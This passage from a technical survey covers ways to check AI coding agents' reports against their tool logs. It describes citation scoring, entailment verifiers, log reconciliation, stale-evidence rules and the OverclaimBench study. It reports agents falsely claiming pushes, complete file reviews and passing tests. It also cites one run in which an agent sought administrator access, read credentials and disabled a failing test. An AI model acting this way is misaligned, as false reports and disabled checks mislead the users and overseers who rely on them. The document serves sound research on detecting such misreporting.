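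The second and third rules need some tolerance. Terminal output can contain invisible color codes and line breaks that a quotation leaves out, and an agent may reasonably write "about 150 ms" when the log has 144 ms. A program that requires an exact match will flag acceptable claims like these, but one that allows too much rounding will miss real errors.

How the fourth rule applies depends on which command ran. The search tool `grep` returns 0 when it finds a match and 1 when it finds none. A final search that found no remaining calls to `legacy_login` would be strong evidence for C3, but a checker that treated every nonzero status as a failure would reject it. The checker must therefore interpret each status according to the tool that returned it, at least for common tools.

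One system enforces the first and third rules while the agent is still working. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes DREAMS, which runs simulations of materials. An early version sometimes invented final results, made up values for later steps or reported success when a tool had reported failure. The newer design, still in development, gives every tool result a unique reference that only a tool call can create. A person marks the settings that most affect the answer. Before the agent can use a value for one of these settings, it has to cite the earlier result that produced the value. A program then confirms that the cited result exists and that its value equals the one the agent supplied.

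The group's claim that an agent can't fabricate a reference that passes both checks holds only for invented results. An agent can still cite a real result that has the right value and the wrong meaning. The group calls such references "cross-wired" and gives the example of a reference for one simulation setting that points to a test of a different setting. A judge model therefore reviews the references that pass both checks. During development, it caught a value whose reference pointed to a calculation's input file instead of its output file.

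### Looking up every name in the log

Another rule works even without citations, by looking for every name and number in the report among the tools' outputs. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, introduce a language for writing rules about logs, such as a rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation. They write the rule about names, which they call grounding, as:

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)

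Here a is the agent's final answer and τ is the log. The set ent(a) contains the identifiers, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(τ) contains those in the tools' outputs. The answer passes if every item in ent(a) is also in out(τ).

The whole login report would pass this check because its only names and numbers, `auth/session.py`, 44 and `legacy_login`, all appear in the log. The words "pushed" and "every" make two of the claims false, but the check doesn't cover them.

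Elkoussy and Perez tested the rule on 1,917 logs. Three models had to find where a particular function or class was defined in one of 16 open-source Python projects, using tools that listed directories and read files. Half of the runs used stricter instructions, under which the model had to refuse if it couldn't find the answer in the code it had read. The program used in this test checked file paths, function signatures and identifiers, but not numbers. It accepted only items from files that the agent had opened.

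A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the log supported every factual claim in each answer. The judge read the question, the log and the answer five times, and its average verdict counted. The rule passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of the logs, which implies approximately these counts:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepted | 47 | 354 |
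| Rule rejected | 76 | 1,440 |

Nearly all of the agreement came from answers that both rejected. Cohen's kappa was only 0.09.

Of the 123 answers that the judge accepted, 76 had failed the rule, so passing the rule was not necessary for acceptance. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient, but the counts support only "not sufficient". One likely reason for these 76 acceptances is that the judge could accept a path from any tool result, while the rule ignored paths that appeared only in a directory listing. The rule also rejects an entire answer if one name or path doesn't match, so one long answer failed even though 53 of its 76 names and paths matched.

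The 354 answers that only the rule accepted show that a matching name can be weak evidence. About 85% of the answers that passed the rule came from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B. This model often opened a file and then wrongly named it as the location of a function. These answers passed because the path they gave matched a path in the log.

Refusals also passed, because an answer such as "I don't know" contains no names to look up. Under the stricter instructions, refusals made up 91.7% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-397B and 71.4% of those from Gemma-4-31B. A vague report would also pass more easily, because it gives the check less to look up.

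Passing the rule did not indicate that an answer was correct. Under the ordinary instructions, about 7% of the Qwen3.5-9B answers that passed were correct, compared with 16% of those that failed. None of the answers from Qwen3.5-397B passed, but about half were correct, probably because the model had learned about popular projects in training. An agent can't have learned in training whether it pushed a commit an hour ago, so an unmatched name in a work report is more suspicious than one in an answer about a well-known library.

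### A false claim that passes every rule

C3, "replaced every call to `legacy_login`", passes all of these rules. E6, E7 and E8 exist, and the claim quotes `legacy_login` exactly from E6. If the agent had added that the calls were in four files, that number would also match. The search and both edits succeeded, and the only name in the claim appears in a tool's output.

To find the error, a checker has to recognize that "every" refers to the four files in E6 and that E7 and E8 cover only two of them. A programmer could write a rule that lists the files that were found but not edited, but the checker would first have to recognize that checking the claim requires this comparison.

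*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Rules can be used to check whether a log entry exists and to help check whether it supports the claim, but judging its adequacy also requires knowing the reader's purpose. For example, a plugin test that uses a stand-in for the real program can support the claim "the standalone test passed" and still be inadequate for someone deciding whether to install the plugin.

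### What it means for an entry to support a claim

Research on citations has a standard definition of support, called "attributable to identified sources". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, consider a statement s, a time t and a set of cited passages P. The statement is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence:

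"According to P, s", with s interpreted at time t

C4 fails the test because nobody who read "ahead of remote by 1 commit" in E10 would agree that "according to E10, the agent pushed to the remote". C2 passes because a reader would accept that "according to E4, all 44 authentication tests pass".

The test requires a statement that makes sense on its own, so Rashkin and colleagues first rewrite a sentence such as "He was 25 years old" to state its full meaning in context, much as a claim extractor does.

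The definition allows some reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader has to add the numbers and know that these three films form the trilogy. The claim "ran 44 tests twice" needs a similar step, because E2 lists 3 failures and 41 passes but not their total. People can disagree about how much background knowledge to allow, and Rashkin and colleagues report only moderate to high agreement among trained annotators. Even a perfect automatic judge would therefore sometimes disagree with people.

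A claim can also be attributable to a source without being true, because the definition covers only whether the source supports the claim. The quality of the source is left to other checks. If an agent's test contains a mistake and passes when it should fail, the claim "the test passed" is still attributable to the log.

### Citation recall and precision

An entailment model can apply this kind of test automatically by predicting whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* introduced ALCE, a widely used way to score citations with such a model. Its entailment function φ returns 1 if the premise supports the hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

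Citation recall measures whether a statement's citations support it when taken together. For a statement s:

recall(s) = 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages, s) = 1; otherwise recall(s) = 0

Citation precision looks for citations that add nothing. A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it:

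φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1

A citation's precision is 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The overall scores average recall over statements and precision over citations.

To score the login report, assume that φ makes no mistakes and that the test names in E2 show that one of the failing tests reproduced the session bug:

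| Claim | Do the cited entries support it together? | Recall | Citations with a precision of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| C2 | Yes | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| C3 | No | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| C4 | No | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| C5 | It has no citations | 0 | none to score |

citation recall = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40

citation precision = 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44

C1 needs all three of its citations, but C2 needs only E4. C2 also cites E3, which records an edit and is irrelevant to the number of passing tests.

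C2 passes because E4 records 44 passing tests. The agent edited `auth/token.py` afterwards, so the result may be out of date, but φ never receives that edit because C2 doesn't cite it. A better entailment model would give the same verdict because it wouldn't receive the edit either. Finding such an edit requires searching the rest of the log.

Some reasonable claims and citations also score too low. C5 gets 0 because it has no citation, although no single entry could prove that the agent did not change the database configuration. The citations for C3 all get 0, although E7 and E8 record two of the replacements.

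*ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related problem with ALCE. When one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports only part of it, ALCE marks the second as irrelevant, even if it is a reasonable citation. Suppose an agent writes "edited and committed `api.py`" and cites E7, the edit, and E9, the commit. If the commit's output listed the changed files, E9 alone could support the whole sentence, and ALCE would mark E7 as irrelevant, even though a reviewer who wanted to see the edit would still need it. *ALiiCE* avoids this by scoring each claim in a sentence separately.

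φ makes mistakes. In ALCE's evaluation, φ's verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision.

The calculation can also take many model calls. A claim with n citations needs one call for recall and up to 2n more for precision, so C1 alone could need seven.

### How accurate verifiers are on documents

The number of calls is one reason researchers have trained small models for this task. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model with 770 million parameters that predicts whether a document supports a claim.

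The researchers trained the small model on examples written by GPT-4. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a pair of sentences that support it only when read together, then wrote one document containing both sentences and another with one of them missing. The first document supports the fact and the second usually doesn't, so the small model has to learn to detect missing evidence. The same method might produce training data from logs. For example, removing the test run from a session's log would leave the claim that the tests passed unsupported.

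The researchers tested the model on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 10 datasets with human labels, and measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

The small model scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, where guessing would score 50%. But checking the roughly 13,000 test examples cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting the claims into smaller ones before checking them raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and doubled its cost.

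*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets of answers with cited evidence. In each test set, half of the claims have enough support from their cited evidence. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained to judge whether the evidence supports a claim scored only about 80% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

GPT-4 tended to be too lenient. It wrongly accepted 33.2% of all the claims it checked from AI search engines and wrongly rejected 3.5%. Half of the claims lacked support, so it accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported ones. That share fell to 39% when GPT-4 explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, but it also rejected more supported claims. A checker of agents' reports that was this lenient would let overclaims through.

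Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 errors made by GPT-3.5. In over 66% of them, the model had missed a detail, such as a number or an event, or had failed to draw an inference that people make naturally. Another 26.8% occurred because the annotators had read the whole web page, while the model received only an excerpt.

SourceCheckup applies the same kind of check to medical answers and their web sources. An early paper on the system, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time about whether sources were relevant. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that doctors' independent assessments further supported their results. SourceCheckup's results showed that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when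 the model searched for sources before answering.

These percentages are mostly outdated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 or earlier, and a current model would probably do better on the same tests. But newer systems' judgments still differ from people's, as with the method Hirsch and colleagues used in 2026 to trace citation errors. Models are also likely to keep missing details and context in logs, which contain many similar numbers and whose entries often depend on information in other entries.

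### What changes when the source is a log

Most verifiers were trained and tested on prose. The documents in LLM-AggreFact include Wikipedia paragraphs, interviews and web text, so a verifier that scores well on it may not do as well on terminal output.

Log output is often terse. A test run may log only "44 passed", and a reader needs the command to know that these were authentication tests and the tool's conventions to know that none failed. Some commands print nothing when they succeed, which leaves an entailment model with an empty premise. A checker can turn each entry into a short description before the judge reads it, such as "The agent ran the authentication tests. Exit status 0. Output: 44 passed." A fixed template is safer than a model for writing these descriptions, because a model might add a conclusion that the log doesn't support.

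**Missing context** causes errors even with web pages. A log entry may depend on the folder where the command ran, a setting changed earlier or the user's request. In the case from Yang and colleagues, for example, an agent's push succeeded but went to the wrong repository. To catch the error, a judge needed to know which pull request the user wanted updated. But when Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and the full response along with the claim and its evidence, its verdicts didn't improve and sometimes got worse. A checker could start by giving the judge the cited entry, its command and the user's request, and let the judge ask for more.

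A log also contains code, so a judge checking the claim "added a test for expired tokens" has to read the edit and understand what the new test does. A model trained on news summaries may match the words "expired" and "token" but miss that the test never sets an expiry date. Models also did poorly on specialized material in AttributionBench, where none scored much above 60% on questions written by experts in different fields, even after training.

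The **evidence may be spread over several entries**. *MiniCheck* accepts a claim if at least one document supports it:

M(claim) = the highest value of M(document, claim) across the documents

This would reject C1, because none of E2, E3 and E4 supports it alone. The researchers suggest joining several documents together when a claim needs more than one, but their datasets didn't require it, so they didn't test how well this works when the evidence is far apart. Joining log entries raises two further problems:

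- The combined text can be too long. *ALiiCE* describes a case in which the joined passages exceeded the entailment model's limit, so the model could lose part of the evidence or give too little attention to the part that mattered. One test run can produce thousands of lines.
- The order matters. Three failures followed by 44 passes suggest a successful fix, while 44 passes followed by three failures suggest a new bug. A checker should therefore keep the identifiers and the original order when it joins entries, even if the agent cited them in a different order.

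A judge's prior knowledge can also influence its verdicts. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that their judge used its knowledge of well-known Python libraries to decide whether answers were correct, although its task was to compare them with the log. In a separate test, they gave the judge only the question and the answer. Under the ordinary instructions, when it marked an answer from either of the two larger models as wrong, it was right 76.6% to 87.5% of the time. Such knowledge helps a judge check facts about a library, but it could also lead the judge to accept "the tests pass" because the code looks correct, even if the agent never ran the tests.

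### A judge that reads tool results

The DREAMS group has tested judges on evidence that is closer to an agent's log. Its benchmark contains 145 realistic cases based on materials simulations, of which 62 are legitimate results and 83 are convincing fakes. Some fakes contain a number with no source. Others pass an invented value through a calculator so that it appears to come from a tool, or use a setting from an unrelated calculation. Each of five models judged every case three times, and the majority verdict counted.

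The group gives separate error counts for three of the models. The last column shows what the same error rates would mean if only 5% of claims were fake:

| Judge | Fakes caught | Legitimate cases flagged | Precision on the benchmark | Precision if 5% of claims were fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80 of 83 | 1 of 62 | 99% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 of 83 | 10 of 62 | 89% | 24% |
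| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 83 | 8 of 62 | 90% | 27% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most fakes, but about three in four of its flags would be false alarms if only one claim in 20 were fake. A reviewer might soon start to ignore its flags. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm, and two or three would have lowered it considerably.

These results probably overstate how well the judges would do elsewhere. The researchers wrote the benchmark and used it to tune the judge's instructions, although they required any improvement for one model to hold for the others. When a judge disagreed with the intended answer, they read the test case and often concluded that it was flawed. DREAMS also gives its judge more information than an ordinary log would, because the agent has to explain every setting and state the purpose of every tool call. The judge reads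 these explanations along with the results, whereas a coding agent's log may contain only the command and its output.

In the one run for which the group published figures, the judge used 515,887 of the 4,990,911 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about 10%.

### Using rules and a judge together

A checker can run the rules first and send only the citations that pass to a model judge. If the cited entry doesn't exist or doesn't contain the quotation, the citation fails, and the model's judgment can't change that. Passing the rules should count for much less than failing them, since C3 and C4 both pass.

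The rules can also be used to check the judge. If the judge has to quote the words that led to its verdict, a program can look for those words in the cited entry. This check is useful because models sometimes invent quotations from logs, as Dai and colleagues found. A program can also do the arithmetic once the judge has identified which numbers to add or compare.

A yes-or-no verdict would hide differences between failed claims. *MiniCheck* puts contradicted claims and claims without enough evidence into one category, because contradictions were rare in its datasets. In an agent's report, the difference affects what should happen next. E6, E7 and E8 partly support C3, so the agent could finish the last two files or name the two it changed. E10 contradicts C4, so the agent should push the commit or withdraw the claim. C5 has no citation, so a judge has no entry to read.

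## Reconciling the whole report with the whole log

Checking citations one at a time lets the report's writer choose the evidence. Suppose the agent in the invented login example had cited only E7 and E8 for "replaced every call to `legacy_login`". A judge would have seen two successful edits but not the search in E6, which found calls in four files. Citation checks also miss the edit made after the tests in E4, and there is no log entry to cite for a claim that something didn't happen.

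The same problem occurs in real sessions. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and told the user that it was "already on that PR". The push would have made a plausible citation, but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code did not contain the fix. To find the error, a checker has to look for the merge as well as the push.

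### The two passes

Reconciliation goes through every claim and then through every log entry, whatever the report cites:

```
# From the report to the log
for each claim c:
    if an entry contradicts c and no later entry replaces its result:
        flag c as contradicted
    if c reports an action and no entry records it:
        flag c as having no matching event
    if c reports an outcome:
        t = the latest entry that tested the outcome
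        if there is no t: flag c as unverified
        else if a relevant file changed after t: flag c as stale
    if c is universal:
        list the cases c covers and flag those without evidence
    if c is negative:
        flag every entry that records the denied event
        if there is none: accept c as far as the log is complete

# From the log to the report
for each entry e:
    if e is consequential and no claim covers it:
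        list e as unreported
```

On the login example, the procedure gives these results:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1: "fixed the session bug in `auth/session.py`" | Possibly stale | E4 tested the fix, but the edit in E5 may affect the same code |
| C2: "all 44 authentication tests pass" | Stale | The agent edited `auth/token.py` in E5, after the tests passed in E4 |
| C3: "replaced every call to `legacy_login`" | Two of four files | No entry edits `admin.py` or `jobs.py` |
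| C4: "pushed to the remote" | Contradicted, with no matching event | The log has no push, and E10 shows an unpushed commit |
| C5: "did not touch the database configuration" | Accepted as far as the log is complete | No entry changes a database configuration file |
| None | Unreported event | No claim covers the edit in E5 |

Because the report leaves out E5, someone who reads only the report has no reason to doubt the test result.

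The search for contrary entries has to consider when each entry was recorded. E2 records three failures, which seems to contradict "all 44 authentication tests pass", but E4 is a later run of the same tests. When Yang and colleagues labeled real reports, they similarly used a later check as evidence about a claim only if it concerned the same target, conditions and state, after allowing for any changes in between.

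Some log entries that contradict a report are easy to spot once a checker looks for them. *AgentSWE*, the study of agents that build other agents, describes a builder running on Qwen3.6 that called its web-research agent complete and validated and said all the agent's citations resolved. One round earlier, a judge had reported finding no matching citations.

An agent may also explain away a contrary entry, for example by reporting that a failing test is unrelated to its work. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels such an explanation as supported by a baseline test, unverified, or contradicted by the log. A baseline test shows how the code behaved before the agent changed it. E2 is the baseline test in the login example, so if one of its three failures had remained at the end, the agent could have cited E2 to show that the failure predated its edits.

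### Stale evidence

Evidence is stale if it supported a claim when the harness recorded it but no longer does because of a later change. In the part of *AgentSWE* where agents built a new agent from scratch, six builder reports were unsupported. In four of them, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

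A change can make a test result out of date even if the agent never touches the repaired code again. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a paper on selective verification for coding agents, describes runs in which the tests passed with two modified files, one of them a generated parser table. The agent then restored the old version of the table as cleanup and submitted its work without testing again. The repair was intact, but the submitted files no longer matched the ones that had passed. A checker therefore has to compare all the delivered files with the ones the agent tested.

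Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, turns this into a rule for accepting a coding agent's claim that a repair is complete. Each task has two named checks. The latest result of each must be a pass, and the record of that pass must include the hash of the final source code. A missing or unknown result does not count as a pass. Both checks must also pass again after the agent stops.

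Comparing file hashes is more accurate than checking whether any edit came after the test. If an agent changes a file and then changes it back, the hash returns to its earlier value and the old test result applies again.

The rule can still be too strict. Correcting the spelling in a help page changes the project's hash but probably not the result of any authentication test. A checker could reduce such false alarms by considering only the files that the test uses, but it could easily miss one. In one of Gao's cases, an agent working on the testing tool pytest deleted a return value from a function next to the one it was meant to fix. Pytest used that function at startup, so it crashed before running any tests. When it is unclear which files are relevant, "possibly stale" is the safer label, and rerunning the tests will usually show whether the earlier result still holds.

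A crash like this also shows why a checker should not fall back on an earlier passing result when the latest run has no result. In another of Gao's cases, an edit to the web framework Django stopped the test runner from starting, and the agent claimed a fix anyway. When Gao bypassed the startup problem and ran the two requested tests, both failed.

Fresh evidence can be inadequate too. One Django task was to repair an output object's `flush` command, which sends waiting text on immediately. The agent did not fix the command and instead made every write send its text on immediately. The official test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text and checked whether any flush had occurred. It passed on the final code because the writes had triggered flushes. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling the command, the repair failed. Comparing times or hashes would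 not have exposed this error, because the test could not distinguish a working `flush` command from flushes triggered by writes.

Gao's repair experiments used two fairly small models, with 24 and 30 billion parameters, on 31 tasks. They show how a passing test can mislead a checker, but not how often this happens with current agents.

### Universal and negative claims

To check a universal claim, a checker needs a list of everything the claim covers. In the login example, the agent's own search provides that list. But if the agent had searched only two folders, a checker that relied on E6 would also miss anything outside them. Where possible, the list should come from a source other than the agent. The harness can list the files in a project, and the user may have named the items to change in the request.

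Yang and colleagues describe a case where the agent's own record of its work would have been an incomplete list of what the task required. The task was to replace text boxes with a menu of domains. The agent updated a form component and the server code, the build passed, and it reported "All changes are in place". It had finished every item it worked on, but the page also had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used text boxes. The agent found them only when it inspected the page's source again.

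When a claim is negative, a matching log entry counts against it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's matching program accepts a claim such as "I did not modify the config" if no log entry touches the named target. A checker also has to decide what counts as touching the target. Reading a configuration file doesn't modify it, so for this claim the checker should look for changes and ignore reads. "Did not touch" is less clear, and a cautious checker would report any reads and let the reviewer decide.

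A checker can confirm that something did not happen only after the log's last entry. An agent may leave a file unchanged for 50 tool calls and then change it on the next one, and a step that seems missing may still happen. For the same reason, Elkoussy and Perez's program must wait until the run ends to evaluate rules that require an event to occur eventually.

### OverclaimBench

The most developed test of this kind checks a single universal claim, that an agent has read all the files it was supposed to review. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks for agents: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and turning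 a software team's backlog into a plan.

Each task has between 100 and 519 files that count toward the score. Each of the eight proprietary models tested could fit all of a task's files in its context window. The researchers did not break any tools or put pressure on the agents, and they instructed each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

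**Which files the agent touched.** A program converts every line in the files to lowercase, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and then finds the lines that occur in only one file. A file counts as touched if any of its unique lines appears in a tool result that the agent or one of its subagents received.

This rule depends on what a tool returned, regardless of which tool the agent used. Printing a file through the shell counts, as does a text search that returns one unique line, but a filename in a directory listing does not. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file does not return its contents, and the agent had never received a line from 85 of the modules.

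**What the report claimed.** If the agent touched every file, the program records a complete review without consulting a model. Otherwise a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the agent's final message and saved report, along with the program's list of touched and untouched files. It does not receive the log. It chooses one of three labels:

- *Admission*: the report discloses that the review was incomplete.
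- *Omission*: the report does not disclose the gap, but does not explicitly claim a complete review either.
- *Explicit overclaim*: the report falsely claims that the agent read all the files.

Smyth and colleagues call the last two "misleading".

The program therefore determines what the agent read, and the judge only has to interpret the report. This is easier than the task given to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model, which had to match claims to actions in the log and was too lenient toward the agents. The same division would work for the claim "replaced every call to `legacy_login`". A program could establish that the agent edited two of the four files, and the judge would decide whether the claim covers all four.

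Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts from the judge on each of the 774 incomplete runs. All eight agreed on 91.1% of the runs, and most disagreements were about whether a misleading report was an omission or an explicit overclaim. This shows that the judge was consistent but doesn't establish that its verdicts were correct.

**What the agents did.** The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each task. They recorded the lines needed to identify each defect and used a second judgment by the same model to determine whether the report mentioned it. The 1,140 runs gave these results:

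| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and about four in five of the reports from those runs were misleading. Some claims were far from the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after touching one. Claude Opus 5 described its review of 221 files as "not a sample" although it never opened 46 of them, including the one with the defect it missed.

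All twelve models gave misleading reports in more than half of their incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, but in different ways. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left the gap undisclosed in 65.9%. Checking only the claims in the reports would have made Grok-4.6 look much more reliable than it was.

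Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. The main cause was unread evidence, not the false claim itself, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The comparison between the two groups also pools tasks of different difficulty. Reports that admit incomplete coverage have the highest rate of missed defects, but they are more useful than overclaims because the reviewer learns that some files need another look.

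**Delegation.** In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents in 600 runs and prohibited it in another 600. The experiment covered six Claude and GPT models and the same five tasks:

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of unique lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
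| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Explicit overclaims, among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. The last row supports this, but it compares different groups of runs, because delegation turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones. As a share of all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from about 46% to about 31%. Delegation would therefore give a user fewer misleading reports, but when a review was incomplete, the user would have even less reason to trust a report that mentioned no gaps.

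**Limitations.** The high rates come from five demanding tasks, and Smyth and colleagues warn against generalizing them to all agent work. They chose large sets of files with connected defects partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Agents might behave differently if they recognize a test, although the neutral instructions were meant to make recognition less likely. The files and code are available only to approved researchers, so that future models don't learn the planted defects in training.

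The measure of reading is also lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs and received a "touched every file" verdict after reading 57% of the lines. A stricter rule would find more false claims but would also penalize agents that sensibly searched a file instead of printing all of it.

Even a complete record of reading cannot show that an agent checked what it read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one flawed proof and asked it to approve the document. Some runs silently restated the faulty step correctly, then certified that every step was justified. The log would show that the model had received every line, but someone would have to look at the proof to test the claim that the model had checked them.

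### Which omissions to flag

A report summarizes the log, so it has to omit some entries. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's average omission score was 0.906, so a checker that flagged every unmentioned entry would produce a list almost as long as the log. The checker needs to flag only the omissions that could change what the recipient does next. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on claims that determine what they accept, merge, deploy or build on, and the same standard works for omissions.

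By that standard, the most obvious candidates are changes the recipient will inherit. A program can compare the files before and after the session and list every changed file that no claim covers. In the login example, the list contains only `auth/token.py`. The program should group repeated edits to the same file and leave out temporary files the agent created and deleted, unless they affected something else.

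A checker should also flag actions that are hard to undo, even if the final files look normal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched their logs for forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletions, which can destroy earlier work. They found 1,148 among 355,942 actions, or about one for every five sessions. At that rate, a checker could list every such action without overwhelming the reviewer.

Attempts to get around a restriction, including failed ones, are another good candidate. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks that they could not finish without outside help, for example because the source folder was read-only. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to gain administrator access and read protected credentials, then disabled the failing test. Comparing files would reveal the disabled test but not a refused attempt to gain access, so Chen and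 colleagues' detector counts refused requests. It looks for agents guessing or reading credentials, removing or skipping existing tests, and using test-loading files to replace the code under test. It ignores an agent's changes to tests it wrote itself, which are usually ordinary work.

A checker should also list failures that remain at the end and changes that the agent never tested. Chen and colleagues found that agents asking a person for help nearly always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7% of their messages only partly described their progress and what they had verified. The next person would need that information to continue the work. A reviewer rarely needs to know about a failed command that the agent corrected on its next attempt.

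The user's request can make other omissions important. OverclaimBench asks agents to explain the scope of their reviews, so a report that doesn't mention unread files has left out part of the answer. If the user had asked only whether the code contained a particular function, an agent might have found it with one search, and the unread files wouldn't matter.

Fixed rules will miss some important omissions. None of the rules above would select the password-change crash that Xu and colleagues' Django agent found but did not convey in its progress reports, because the crash was neither a changed file nor a dangerous command. A model could read the log for warnings like this, but it would have to judge which ones mattered to the user.

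Listing omissions also removes an incentive for agents to write less. Yang and colleagues warn that a score that penalizes only false claims favors leaving things out. An agent that changed the code after its last test run could avoid a flag by deleting "all 44 authentication tests pass" from its report, without telling the user about the change. The log-to-report pass would still list the untested edit.

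### Conformance checking

Reconciliation resembles conformance checking, a method from process mining, which analyzes the records that computer systems keep of business processes. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes it as comparing a log of what happened with a model of what should have happened. For example, a company might check whether employees approved every order before shipping it.

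The leading technique is alignment, which matches events in the log with steps in the model while keeping both in order. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (Rodríguez-Flores, Armas-Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) defines an alignment as a series of pairs called moves. Each pair contains a log event and a model step, with ≫ in place of whichever is missing. A *synchronous move* has both, a *log move* has only the event, and a *model move* has only the step.

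To apply this to the login example, treat the report as the model. The claims imply an edit to `auth/session.py`, replacements in four files, a passing test run and a push. The test run comes after the edits because the claim that the tests pass is about the delivered code. Leaving out the reads, the search, the first test run and `git status`, the best alignment is:

| Step implied by the report | Log entry | Move |
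|---|---|---|
| Edit `auth/session.py` | E3 | Synchronous |
| ≫ | E4: run the tests | Log |
| ≫ | E5: edit `auth/token.py` | Log |
| Edit `api.py` | E7 | Synchronous |
| Edit `cli.py` | E8 | Synchronous |
| Edit `admin.py` | ≫ | Model |
| Edit `jobs.py` | ≫ | Model |
| Run the tests on the final code | ≫ | Model |
| ≫ | E9: commit | Log |
| Push to the remote | ≫ | Model |

The model moves are claimed steps with no matching event, and the log moves are events that the report doesn't account for. The stale test result appears as both, because the agent ran the tests but not at the point the report implies.

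Each unmatched item adds a cost, and the best alignment is the one with the lowest total. Rehse and colleagues give a score for the overall match:

fitness = 1 − cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst case

If every unmatched item adds a penalty of 1, the best alignment has a total penalty of 7. In the worst case, none of the seven implied steps would match any of the six log entries, for a total penalty of 13. Fitness is therefore 1 − 7/13, or about 0.46.

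In that score, the commit in E9 counts as much as the missing push, although a reader would expect a commit before a push. A checker could correct this by giving reads and routine commits no penalty and unreported edits a high one, which is another way of choosing which omissions to flag. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) uses a similar asymmetry for software logs. Every required operation must appear, but an extra operation is a violation only if the model explicitly disallows it.

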